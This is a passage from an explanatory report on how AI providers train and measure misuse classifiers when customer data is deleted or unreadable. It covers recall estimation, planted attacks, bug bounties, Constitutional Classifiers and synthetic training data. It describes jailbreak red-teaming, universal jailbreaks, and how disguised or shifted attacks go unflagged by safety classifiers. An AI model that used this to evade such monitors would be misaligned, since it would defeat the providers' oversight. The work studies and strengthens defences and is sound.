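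The experiment can't show how much the provider's own customer traffic would add. Alfano and colleagues don't say whose deployment the sessions came from, and the vendor data includes attacks by professional red-teamers. A language model also wrote all the labels. Still, the result supports the view of Cunningham and colleagues that data closer to production would improve classifiers.

### What a 30-day window leaves

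Suppose a provider confirms 500 cases of misuse each month. If it can keep them all, it will have 6,000 after a year. If it must delete each case after 30 days, it will have only about 500, even after ten years.

The archive may be less than 12 times as useful as the window, because old cases resemble current attacks less. Suppose a case loses half its training value every three months. The year's archive is then worth about 2,270 new cases, between four and five times as much as the window. If cases lose half their value every month, the archive is worth about 1,000. So the faster attacks change, the less a provider loses by deleting old examples, and the more it depends on getting new ones.

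Averages don't show what happens to rare attacks. An attack that accounts for 1% of confirmed cases has 60 examples in the archive but five in the window. An attack that stopped two months ago has none in the window, although the instructions for it may still be online. The window also limits investigations, because a provider that first recognises an attack 45 days after it began has already lost the first 15 days of evidence.

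Anthropic's 30-day limit mainly affects traffic that its classifiers did not flag, because the company can keep flagged traffic for longer. The unflagged traffic includes attacks the classifiers missed, which a provider would most want to find when it learns of a new attack technique.

### When old attacks return

A classifier keeps what it learned from training examples after they are deleted, but the next update can lose that knowledge. If the provider trains a new classifier from scratch on the past 30 days of data, it won't have learned from older attacks. If the provider continues training the existing classifier on new cases only, the changes can overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

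Sangfor avoids this by keeping its data. For every update, it trains a new classifier on the examples retained from all earlier rounds, and it can discard a bad version without affecting the next. After five further updates, the classifier's F1 score on classical Chinese rewriting had fallen only from 96.7 to 96.2. Sangfor also keeps test examples of each old threat, and it doesn't release a new version if the score on any old threat has dropped by more than five points. A provider that had deleted those test examples might not learn that an old attack works again until someone uses it.

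Research on continual learning looks for ways to preserve old knowledge without old examples. One standard method, elastic weight consolidation, first measures how important each of the classifier's parameters is for its existing task. The provider can then delete the examples and keep only these measurements. In later training, the method penalises changes to the important parameters:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

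L_new is the loss on the new examples, θ*_i is the old value of parameter i, F_i is its importance, and λ sets how strongly the method protects old knowledge. The classifier can't learn the new attack if λ is too high, and it can forget the old ones if λ is too low.

*JailDAM* (2025) presents a detector for models that accept images as well as text. The detector needs no harmful training examples. It starts with a memory built from written safety guidelines and updates this memory during use.

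Yang and colleagues tested a simpler approach, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the existing parameters and trains a small number of new ones. They updated a small classifier on ten kinds of jailbreak, one prompt at a time, using about 50 prompts of each kind. Its median F1 score on ordinary prompts was then 85% with LoRA and 80% when they retrained all the parameters. With both methods, the median detection rate on test examples of the new attack was 100%.

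Yang and colleagues also trained one classifier on all ten attacks in sequence, without resetting it. Right after learning each attack, it caught 100% of the test examples of that attack. They conclude that it also retained what it had learned about earlier attacks, but they did not retest it on the first attack after it had learned the tenth. Their updates also contained only harmful prompts, so a classifier that flagged anything in an unusual format would have scored just as well on the new attacks. The test for forgetting would not have revealed false alarms on harmless prompts in unusual formats, because it used only plain-language prompts. Sangfor's trouble with harmless role-play shows that such false alarms are a realistic danger.

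## Can a provider tell how well its classifier works on traffic it cannot read?

A provider can measure a classifier's precision by reviewing flagged traffic, but not its recall, which also depends on the misuse the classifier missed. Under most of the terms described above, the provider either deletes unflagged requests or lets nobody read them.

### What flagged traffic leaves out

Suppose a million requests include 445 cases of misuse, and the classifier flags 400 of them along with 1,000 harmless requests. Under selective retention, the provider keeps only the 1,400 flagged requests. Its reviewers can work out from these that precision is 29%. But the records include none of the misuse that the classifier missed, so recall calculated from them is 100%, however many cases it missed.

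Anthropic's 30-day logs include unflagged requests, but a flag is the only trigger for human review that Anthropic names, so the labels come mainly from flagged traffic. For customers with zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI staff see only the type and severity of a flagged activity, so they can't read the flagged content to measure even the classifier's precision.

Training on what the classifier caught makes the problem worse. Say attackers use two methods 200 times each, and the classifier catches 95% of the first and 5% of the second. The next training set then has 190 examples of the first method and 10 of the second. The new classifier gets better at catching the method the old one already caught, and its precision doesn't show how much of the other method it misses. OpenAI's early training loop included labelling some purely random traffic, but selective retention removes that step.

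Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that the standard corrections for biased samples often can't solve it. Those corrections give extra weight to under-represented kinds of cases, which is impossible if a kind is absent. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates only under two conditions. Cases with the same recorded features must be equally likely to be misuse whether or not they have a label, and every kind of case must have some chance of getting one. Otherwise, the data can at best narrow recall to a range. In the example above, that range runs from 0.04%, if every unflagged request was misuse, to 100%, if none was.

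### The same mistake in medicine

Doctors usually send a man for a prostate biopsy only if his blood test is above some threshold, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer. If researchers judge the test only by the patients who had a biopsy, they overestimate its sensitivity (recall). This is called verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a widely used correction for it in 1983.

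Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients who have a scan. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of whom have a biopsy, and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy anyway and 5 have cancer. Among patients with a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. The correction applies the rates found by biopsy to everyone with the same scan result:

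(100 × 50/75) / (100 × 50/75 + 400 × 5/40) = 67/117 = 57%

The correction assumes that only the scan result influences who has a biopsy. It also depends on the 40 biopsies of patients with normal scans. A provider that reads only flagged traffic has no equivalent data, so the fraction 5/40 becomes 0/0 and the correction cannot be calculated.

A few checks are not enough either. The corrected sensitivity would have been 77% if the 40 biopsies had found two cancers, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers cite a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% sensitivity after correction. The researchers had found no missed cases, and finding just one would have lowered the figure to 70%.

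Researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, of which 26% had this bias but did not recognise it.

### Estimating misuse from scores alone

A provider may be able to keep scores even when it can't keep text. Anthropic retains the results of its safety classifiers under ZDR, and they show how often the classifier flags something. Write r for recall, f for the false positive rate and π for prevalence. The flag rate q is then

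q = rπ + f(1 − π)

because flags come either from misuse that the classifier catches or from harmless requests that it gets wrong. Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978:

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

With recall of 0.9, a false positive rate of 0.001 and a flag rate of 0.14%, the estimated prevalence is 0.0004/0.899, or about 0.0445%. This is the 445 cases in a million from the example above, and the provider can calculate it without reading any requests.

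When a harm is rare, most flags are false alarms, so this estimate of prevalence is very sensitive to the false positive rate. Even after a test on 100,000 harmless prompts, a measured false positive rate of 0.1% could really be 0.08% or 0.12%. With the same flag rate, prevalence would be 0.067% in the first case and 0.022%, about a third as much, in the second.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests were positive, or 5.3%. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance came from the study used to measure the test's errors, which included only 32 people without HIV.

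The estimator can also give a negative prevalence. This happens when the flag rate falls below the assumed false positive rate, and it shows that one of the inputs is wrong. It could easily happen after a classifier is retrained. Anthropic's retraining of its biology classifier cut fallbacks by about 85% without any change in what users were asking, so putting the new flag rate into the formula with the old false positive rate would probably have given a negative estimate.

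Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend the idea to any number of categories, for example harmless, cyberattack and biological weapon. Let C be a table in which each entry gives the probability that the classifier returns verdict i when the true label is j. If **q** lists how often each verdict occurs in new traffic and **π** lists the unknown frequencies of the true labels, then **q** = C**π**, and so

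**π** = C⁻¹**q**

With two categories this is the Rogan-Gladen estimator again. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, as long as someone has measured its errors on labelled data. The method makes three assumptions:

- within each category, new traffic looks like the labelled data, and only the frequencies of the categories have changed (label shift)
- every category in the new traffic also occurs in the labelled data
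- the classifier's verdicts differ enough between categories for C to have an inverse

Under these assumptions, a change in the classifier's verdict rates always means that the true frequencies have changed, so a provider can test for a change without new labels. Lipton and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that usually flags 0.1% of patients but flags 5% one January. Label shift is a reasonable assumption there, because an outbreak makes pneumonia more common but doesn't change how it looks on an X-ray. But attackers do change how their requests look, often because a classifier has started to catch them.

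### When attackers change method

Suppose attackers adopt a new jailbreak, and recall falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Misuse is exactly as common as before. The flag rate becomes

0.5 × 0.000445 + 0.001 × 0.999555 = 0.00122

or about 0.122%. If the provider doesn't know that recall has changed, it still uses 0.9 in the estimator and gets a prevalence of about 0.025%. Misuse seems to have fallen by almost half, when in fact the number of attacks that get through has risen from about 45 to 222 per million requests.

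The provider would notice the change, because a fall from 1,400 flags to 1,222 is too large to be chance. But two other events could have produced the same flag rate:

| What happened | Recall | False positive rate | Prevalence | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0445% | 0.140% | 29% |
| Attackers changed method | 50% | 0.1% | 0.0445% | 0.122% | 18% |
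| Misuse became rarer | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0247% | 0.122% | 18% |
| Harmless requests caused fewer false alarms | 90% | 0.082% | 0.0445% | 0.122% | 33% |

Reading the flagged traffic would rule out the last row, since precision would have risen instead of falling, but it would not distinguish a new attack method from a real drop in misuse. The flag rate multiplied by precision equals recall multiplied by prevalence, so however much flagged traffic the provider labels, it learns only that product. *SCARCE* (2026) uses the same identity to estimate the rate of rare model failures, dividing by a recall figure measured beforehand. Its result is exact only if precision and recall are the same in the new population as in the old one.

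The full distribution of scores contains more information than the flag rate. If only prevalence has changed, the new distribution should be a mixture of the old distributions for harmless traffic and misuse, in new proportions. An excess of scores just below the threshold would not fit any such mixture and would suggest that attacks have changed. But a well-disguised attack gets a low score. In the example, 178 more attacks per million go unflagged, and if their scores are like those of ordinary requests, the provider cannot detect them among nearly 999,000 others.

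### Reading a small random sample

The most direct remedy is to keep a random sample of unflagged traffic and have a person or a model label it. Each misuse case found this way then counts for more than one. If the provider kept one unflagged request in 100, each miss in the sample stands for about 100 misses. This is inverse-probability weighting. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes an automated system for content-quality checks, uses it to estimate how much bad content the system passes. Simplified, with p_i for the probability that item i was chosen for review, the formula is

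false negative rate = (sum of 1/p_i over misses found) / (sum of 1/p_i over all misuse found)

Flagged requests have p_i = 1 if the provider reviews all of them.

In the running example, a one-in-100 sample would contain about 9,990 unflagged requests but on average only 0.45 of the 45 misses. About 64% of such samples would contain no misses, and the provider would then estimate recall at 100%. Each sampled miss counts as 100, so one miss would give an estimate of 400/500, or 80%, and two would give 67%. No sample could give the true figure of 90%. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in medical screening, where programmes aim to miss few cases, so researchers have few missed cases to count.

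If a kind of case makes up a share s of the traffic, a provider has to label about 3/s requests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. To measure how common such cases are to within roughly 20%, it needs about 100 of them, which means labeling about 100/s requests. The table applies these formulas to the prevalences that Markov and colleagues reported for two older harms, and then to the misses in the running example.

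| What the provider is looking for | Share of the traffic sampled | Sample for a 95% chance of one case | Sample for about 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, in all traffic | 0.04% | 7,500 | 250,000 |
| Hate with threats, in all traffic | 0.017% | 17,600 | 590,000 |
| Missed attacks when recall is 50% | 0.022% | 13,500 | 450,000 |
| Missed attacks when recall is 90% | 0.0045% | 67,200 | 2.2 million |

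The better the classifier, the harder it is to measure its recall precisely, but a provider can detect a large drop in recall with a much smaller sample. A sample of 67,200 unflagged requests would contain about 3 misses if recall were 90% and about 15 if it were 50%. If the provider raised an alarm at eight or more misses, it would be wrong less than 2% of the time in either case. For a service that handles 100 million requests a day, that sample is less than one in 1,000 of a day's requests.

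A provider can shrink the sample by choosing suspicious requests more often and weighting the results to correct for this. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has done this at Pinterest every day for over a year. The chance of selecting a post depends on how many people saw it and on its risk score. A small constant added to the score keeps every post's chance above zero. For the same number of labels, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. Pinterest still labels 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day for each of the three policies the paper gives figures for.

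This helps less with the attacks a provider most wants to find, because a well-disguised attack has a low score and is rarely selected. If one is selected, its weight is so large that it can dominate the estimate. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, making the scores much less accurate widened the estimate's confidence interval by 63% but didn't bias the estimate. Relying too heavily on the scores made the interval almost three times as wide as it was under the setting they recommended.

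Pinterest uses language models for the labelling, which costs about 95% less than using people, but the models also make mistakes. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of content is violating, a labeller with a false positive rate of 0.1% will be wrong about roughly half of the violations it reports. Missed attacks in the running example are over 20 times rarer than that. In the sample of 67,200 requests, the same labeller would mark about 67 harmless requests as misuse, along with at most 3 real misses, so a person would have to check the results.

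That person would read about 70 conversations instead of 67,200, which makes an audit much easier to defend to customers. But the model that selects them still has to process all 67,200, and it may miss the same disguised attacks as the classifier. If only customers without ZDR take part, the audit measures recall only on their traffic and does not cover an attacker using a ZDR customer's stolen credentials.

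### Planting test attacks

A provider can also send its own attacks through the live system and count how many the classifier flags. Because it knows these requests are attacks, it doesn't need users' conversations. If the classifier flags 360 of 400 planted attacks, recall on those attacks is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 87% to 93%. A random sample of a few hundred requests would give a much less precise estimate of recall.

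Outsiders can test a classifier in the same way. *SITO* (2026) sends known harmful and harmless texts to a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. Because precision depends on prevalence, *SITO* calculates it at assumed prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%. The calculation uses the lowest plausible recall and the highest plausible false positive rate to avoid overstating precision when the test set is small.

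Testing a classifier with planted attacks measures its recall only on similar attacks. SC Media reported that Fable 5's safeguards blocked all offensive cyber tasks in Anthropic's tests when nobody tried to evade them. Against the same safeguards, automated red-teamers that had up to 400 turns and could go back a step after being blocked succeeded in 5.4% of attempts. Neither result measures recall on real attackers, whose mix of methods Anthropic doesn't know. Anthropic said that the automated tasks were mostly simple and unrepresentative of real use.

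Planted tests are most useful when the provider repeats them with new attack methods. In the running example, if the planted attacks included the new jailbreak in the right proportion, the provider would find that recall had fallen to 50%. Using that figure in the estimator brings estimated prevalence back to 0.0445%, and the apparent drop in misuse disappears. If the provider keeps planting last year's attacks, measured recall stays at 90% and appears to support the false conclusion that misuse has fallen. Planting is not an option for some harms. For example, a provider can't lawfully collect images of child sexual abuse for a test.

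### Appeals and customers' verdicts

Users can appeal when they believe a classifier was wrong, which gives the provider labels it didn't have to search for. These labels are biased, because a researcher whose work was interrupted is far more likely to appeal than an attacker. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) argue in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta on content moderation, that appeals can still set a lower bound on the number of mistakes. Each successful appeal confirms one mistake, and mistakes that nobody appeals can only add to the total. If a provider states that its false positive rate is 0.05%, and a million requests lead to 700 successful appeals, the true rate is at least about 0.07%, so the stated rate is too low.

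This conclusion holds no matter who appeals, as long as each successful appeal corresponds to a real mistake in the same batch of traffic. The provider has to exclude any decisions it reversed out of goodwill. A low number of successful appeals doesn't show that the classifier is accurate, since the provider could lower that number by rejecting more appeals. For Fable 5, the limit may also be loose because a flagged user usually gets an answer from a weaker model and may not bother to appeal.

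Reports of missed attacks limit recall in the same way. With T attacks correctly flagged and C confirmed misses,

recall ≤ T / (T + C)

If the classifier caught 400 attacks and outsiders later confirmed 60 that it had missed, its recall was at most 87%. The count of caught attacks has to include those caught by every other safeguard that covers the same traffic, or this upper limit comes out too low.

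Agarwal and colleagues consider social media, where many people see a harmful post and any of them can report it. A conversation with a language model usually has only one human participant, and if that person is the attacker, nobody in the conversation will report it. Reports of confirmed misses have to come from victims, investigators or a customer's own security team. Without stored text, the provider may also be unable to match a reported attack to the traffic it came from.

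Customers' verdicts on flags can also bias estimates of precision. OpenAI's ZDR customers can share a conversation when they appeal or want to explain legitimate work, so the text OpenAI receives probably over-represents false alarms. Precision estimated from it would be too low. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic sends flags to the customer, whose staff confirm misuse or clear false alarms. These verdicts could cover every flag, but Anthropic can calculate precision from them only if customers share them with it.

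### Bringing in outside evaluators

Outside evaluators find attacks that the provider's staff didn't think of. For example, Amazon's researchers found a bypass that led to Fable 5's new classifier. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks.

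A submitted jailbreak proves that the classifier misses at least one attack, but it doesn't show how often real attackers use that jailbreak. The new classifier's block rate of over 99% is its recall on only one reported technique. Evaluators generally can't read customer traffic either, so they measure recall on the attacks they supply.

Retention can also deter evaluators. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some organisations testing Fable 5 withheld their proprietary prompts because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days. A private test set is much less useful if the developer might see it, because a good score could then reflect only the developer's preparation for those questions.

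## Can synthetic data and red-teaming replace real abuse?

A provider that can't train on its customers' conversations can have a language model write examples of abuse, or pay people to attack the system and learn from their attempts. The best evidence that this works comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which were trained mainly on model-written text and held up well under thousands of hours of attack. But in direct comparisons, real data has usually done better than synthetic data, and in the most controlled one, more synthetic examples did not close the gap.

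### From written rules to training examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the system that Cunningham and colleagues later improved. The method starts from a constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. The constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, producing or using the most dangerous chemicals. It permits school chemistry, questions about common medications and advice on handling household products safely. It also counts some harmful requests, such as help with a phishing scam, as harmless, because the classifier's only task is to detect content about chemical weapons.

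A version of Claude that has not learned to refuse then writes queries under each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers to each query. Even this model sometimes refuses, so a second model removes the accidental refusals. Otherwise, some examples labelled as weapons advice would be refusals.

The next stage, augmentation, turns each example into many. Software translates it, paraphrases it, changes the instructions that come before it, rewrites it in the style of a known jailbreak, or combines several of these changes. Each variant keeps the original's label because the meaning is supposed to stay the same. Sharma and colleagues found that using more kinds of transformation generally made classifiers more robust. Larger training sets and larger classifiers helped too.

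Automated red-teaming adds attacks that the fixed transformations don't cover. The researchers prompt a model with descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and a forbidden query from the synthetic set, and ask it to invent a new attack. This method can also produce very long attacks and ones that span several turns.

Finally, the training set needs ordinary, harmless text so that the classifier doesn't flag everything that looks unusual. Sharma and colleagues state that they collected this text from outside contractors and used no production data for it. For their prototype, it consisted of preference-modelling datasets, in which people compare a model's answers.

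When the researchers kept the pool but left out the synthetic examples written under the harmless rules, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks. Adding those examples back improved robustness by over 40%. Harmless examples help catch attacks because they allow a lower threshold. A classifier that cannot reliably recognize school chemistry as harmless needs a high threshold to avoid constant false alarms, and a high threshold lets more attacks through.

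### Training on unfinished answers

The input classifier reads a whole prompt and gives one verdict. The output classifier has a harder task, because it must decide after every token whether to stop an answer that is still incomplete. Sharma and colleagues train it with this loss:

L = λ · L_NTP(t₁, …, t_T) + Σ L_BCE(y, p_k), summed over k = 1, …, T

Here t₁ to t_T are the tokens of the answer, and y is the label for the whole answer, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. After reading the first k tokens, the classifier estimates the probability p_k that the whole answer is harmful. L_BCE is the cross-entropy loss described earlier, and it penalises the classifier at every token where its estimate differs from the final label. L_NTP is the usual loss for predicting the next token of a text. It acts as a regulariser, helping to keep the classifier from fitting the training labels too closely,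 and λ sets its weight.

There are two obvious ways to compute p_k from the classifier's raw score z_k. The first is to use the current token's score alone, σ(z_k). This makes training stable but doesn't match how the classifier works in use, where one score above the threshold ends the answer and later low scores cannot undo it. The second is to use the highest score so far. If the first three scores are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, this method gives 0.8 for the third token, where the first method gives 0.2. It matches real use, but only the highest-scoring token then influences each update, which can make training unstable. The researchers therefore move gradually from one method to the other:

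p_k = (1 − ω) · σ(z_k) + ω · max σ(z_j), where the maximum runs over j ≤ k

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training.

A classifier that stops an answer partway through may still act too late. The system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, but in 117 cases the output classifier let harmful information through before it reacted.

### Two systems with different results

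Sharma and colleagues tested two systems, and their best-known results don't all belong to the same one.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| What it blocks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons only |
| Training data from automated red-teaming | Yes | No |
| Who or what attacked it | People, for over 3,000 estimated hours | 5,681 held-out jailbreak attempts |
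| Result | Nobody got answers to all ten target questions | It refused over 95%, against 14% without classifiers |
| Effect on Claude.ai traffic | It refused about 44% | It refused 0.38 percentage points more than the model alone |

For the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a field. About 183 people actively participated. The researchers estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, but they calibrated this estimate with participants' own reports, which may overstate the time.

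None of the 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. When the researchers required detail similar to the unguarded model's, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant on more than six. Even these counts may overstate the danger, because the most successful reports mostly relied on weaknesses in the automated grading. But a system that refuses 44% of traffic is of little use to customers. The bounty showed that classifiers trained without data on customers' abuse can resist determined attackers when false alarms hardly matter.

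For the later version, where they did matter, Sharma and colleagues rewrote the rules, described harmless content in much more detail and reset the thresholds. The new system needed 23.7% more computing power than the model alone. Its test used attack methods that were not among the training transformations, including some designed to get past classifiers. But the attacks all pursued the same ten questions, and nobody adapted them to this version. The researchers also chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset, which may have made the 95% figure slightly too high.

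The 0.38-point increase was measured on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points. Chemists would notice the classifiers much more than other users would. In chemistry-related conversations from WildChat, the classifiers blocked 3.4% of requests that the model would otherwise have answered. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general exam benchmark, but 26% of those from a graduate-level one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes.

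### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues kept the synthetic data recipe but changed the classifier design, ending with the cascade of probe and exchange classifier described earlier. In the silent test on live traffic, the cascade flagged 0.05% of requests. The new design explains little of the drop from 0.38 points, because the researchers' own version of the older design had already brought refusals down to 0.073%. The main gains from the new design were lower compute use and probably greater robustness.

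Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got useful answers to more than five of the eight target questions, and nobody got all eight. The rate of such vulnerabilities was the lowest of any system in the paper, but one finding is too few to prove the ranking. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 of them on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

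An intermediate version had two stages but no probe, and bounty participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in it in 569,000 queries. None of their attacks got it to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The final system has a better record, but experts might still find universal jailbreaks for it, because a bounty measures only what its participants can do for the money on offer.

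The recipe may also have become less purely synthetic. Cunningham and colleagues evaluated their probes on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been used in training, which suggests that other red-teamers' exchanges had been. Such attacks are real in that people devised them against a working system, but those people were seeking answers to Anthropic's questions rather than pursuing their own aims.

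### Telltale words and wrong labels

Model-written examples tend to be too easy to classify. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, when asked directly for conversations with high or low stakes, relied too much on particular words to signal the stakes. A probe trained on such data could learn to detect those words instead of judging the situation. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o invent a variety of situations first.

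OpenAI had met the same problem years earlier, when Markov and colleagues had almost no examples of self-harm or graphic violence to start their labelling loop. They had GPT-3 write some from templates. A template fixed the topic and filled in random details, such as the narrator, the type of text and the quality of the writing. For self-harm, the template also included an instruction not to use the phrase "self-harm". People labelled the results, and OpenAI used them to build a first classifier and train annotators. For subcategories that stayed rare after several rounds of labelling, the researchers showed GPT-3 a few existing examples and had people check what it wrote.

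Another set of templates dealt with bias in the early classifier, which gave high hate scores to harmless phrases that named a group of people. The researchers took insulting sentences and filled the subject with either a demographic group or an object such as a blanket. Only the sentences about groups were hateful, so neither the insult nor the group name was enough to predict the label. Adding 69,000 curated examples raised the AUPRC for hate on production traffic from 0.417 to 0.551.

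*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents. Its generator writes each risky example with a harmless one that shares its surface features, to reduce false alarms on requests that only look dangerous.

Markov and colleagues at OpenAI found that adding noisy synthetic data to training made their classifier worse. They generated twice as many texts as they had in their labelled training set and assumed that each text matched the label requested in the prompt. Earlier studies had reported benefits from noisy synthetic data, but mostly with only a handful of real labels. OpenAI already had a large, carefully labelled set, and the researchers suspect that the errors in the synthetic data diluted it.

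Wrong labels are still a problem with newer models. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim et al., 2025) describes a classifier that the gaming platform Roblox trained on public and synthetic data. One model writes attacks based on the platform's policy, three others answer them, and further models judge the answers. The team checked the judges against GPT-4o, which itself caught 90.4% of the violations that human experts had found but wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless answers. A deployed classifier may need a false positive rate a hundred times lower, so labels of that quality are a weak guide for borderline cases, where accurate labels matter most.

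### How synthetic data compares with real data

Markov and colleagues' experiment is old but unusual in testing both kinds of data on a provider's own traffic. The next table gives the AUPRC after each addition to about 90,000 public examples. The last column shows how much of the total improvement came from the synthetic data.

| Category | Public data | With 69,000 synthetic texts | With 60,000 labelled production texts as well | Part due to synthetic data |
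|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 | 59% |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 | 35% |
| Hate, all | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 | 31% |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 | 28% |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 | 4% |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 | None, the score fell |

The two additions were similar in size, but the real texts produced the larger gain in every category except the first. The comparison is a little unfair to synthetic data, since OpenAI had curated that data to repair particular weaknesses, not to cover every category equally. GPT-3 also produced far weaker text than today's models do.

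Better generators have not removed the difference between real and generated training data. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) had four recent models write training sets of 10 to 590 conversations for probes that detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, or replies that follow the user's instructions. Checkervarty tested each probe on four to six kinds of conversation, each with its own test set. When trained on real examples of the same kind as the test set, the probes reached an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00. With generated examples of the same kind, they reached only 0.84 to 0.96, and adding more generated examples did not close the gap.

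The "real" data here came from public datasets, not production logs, and models wrote parts of it too. Some of its advantage may also come from probes learning to recognise a dataset by its formatting, a shortcut that Fomin found. A probe can use that shortcut when it is trained and tested on the same source, but not when it is trained on generated text. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much real logs would help with next month's attacks.

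It is more useful as a guide to how a provider should spend its effort. The probes for high stakes and for harm were close to their best after only 80 generated examples. Examples of one kind of high-stakes conversation also improved the probe on the other kinds, so variety mattered little. For the instruction probe, examples of one kind helped much less with the rest, and it needed several hundred examples in total. Checkervarty suggests that a provider check in advance whether variety will matter, by generating several kinds of conversation, training a probe on one and using it to score the others.

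Describing the expected traffic to the generator also helped, raising the AUC of most instruction probes by 0.14 to 0.18 but that of the harm probes by at most 0.03. When a model was first given samples from a test set and then wrote the generation prompts itself, the score on that set rose by as much as 0.23. Synthetic data therefore falls short partly because the generator lacks information about the traffic. A few observed cases can supply that information, as can differentially private synthetic text modelled on the logs, which offers more privacy.

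Classifiers with open training data offer another kind of evidence, because researchers can remove part of the data and retrain. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a classifier for finance, medicine and law. They collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia, had GPT-4o write harmful prompts around them, and kept only the examples that at least two of three models placed in the same category. The remaining training data came from existing human-written datasets and real conversations with chatbots. The scores are F1 on prompts, out of 100.

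| Removed from training | Examples removed | Finance, medicine and law test | Average on public tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 93.3 | 85.7 |
| Synthetic specialist data | 19,907 | 85.3 | 85.1 |
| Real chatbot conversations | 8,859 | 93.2 | 84.1 |
| Human-written datasets | 27,887 | 93.4 | 81.3 |

The synthetic data made a large difference on the specialist test and almost none elsewhere. The same process generated both that test and the synthetic training data, so the test was almost bound to favour that data. On the public tests, removing the real conversations lowered scores by 1.6 points, while removing more than twice as many synthetic examples lowered them by 0.6. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic prompts may not capture the variety of live queries, and suggest collecting and labelling real ones over time.

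In the Roblox experiment, Nandwana and colleagues found that F1 on their own policy test fell from 79.6 to 20.3 when they trained without synthetic data. But the synthetic set was the only training data written to Roblox's rules, which cover matters such as luring users to other platforms, so the drop mostly shows that a classifier can't learn rules it has never seen. ToxicChat is better evidence of the synthetic data's value because its prompts come from real chatbot users. F1 there fell from 79.1 to 74.8, though this may just reflect a smaller training set, since removing the synthetic data removed about 174,000 of the 384,000 examples.

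Small classifiers trained on synthetic data can compete with much larger models. *BARRED* (2026) describes 3-billion-parameter classifiers whose training data was generated from a task description and a few unlabelled examples. On four tasks, they matched or beat both frontier models and larger dedicated classifiers. Having models debate each label was essential to the result. This is encouraging for a provider with no data, but the classifiers were compared only with models that were trained differently or not trained for the task, so the result doesn't show how the same classifiers would do if trained on real examples.

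Synthetic data may have worked better for Anthropic because of the kind of harm it targeted. Experts can list in advance most of what a chemical weapons programme would need, and the dangerous content stays much the same however a user disguises the request. An output classifier can also look for that content directly. Self-harm and cyber misuse depend more on how people write and work. That may be why synthetic data did so little for OpenAI's self-harm classifier, and why Alfano and colleagues' cyber probe did much worse on outside sessions when trained only on synthetic ones. Nobody has tested this explanation by running the same experiment on both kinds of harm.

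### Training on automated attacks

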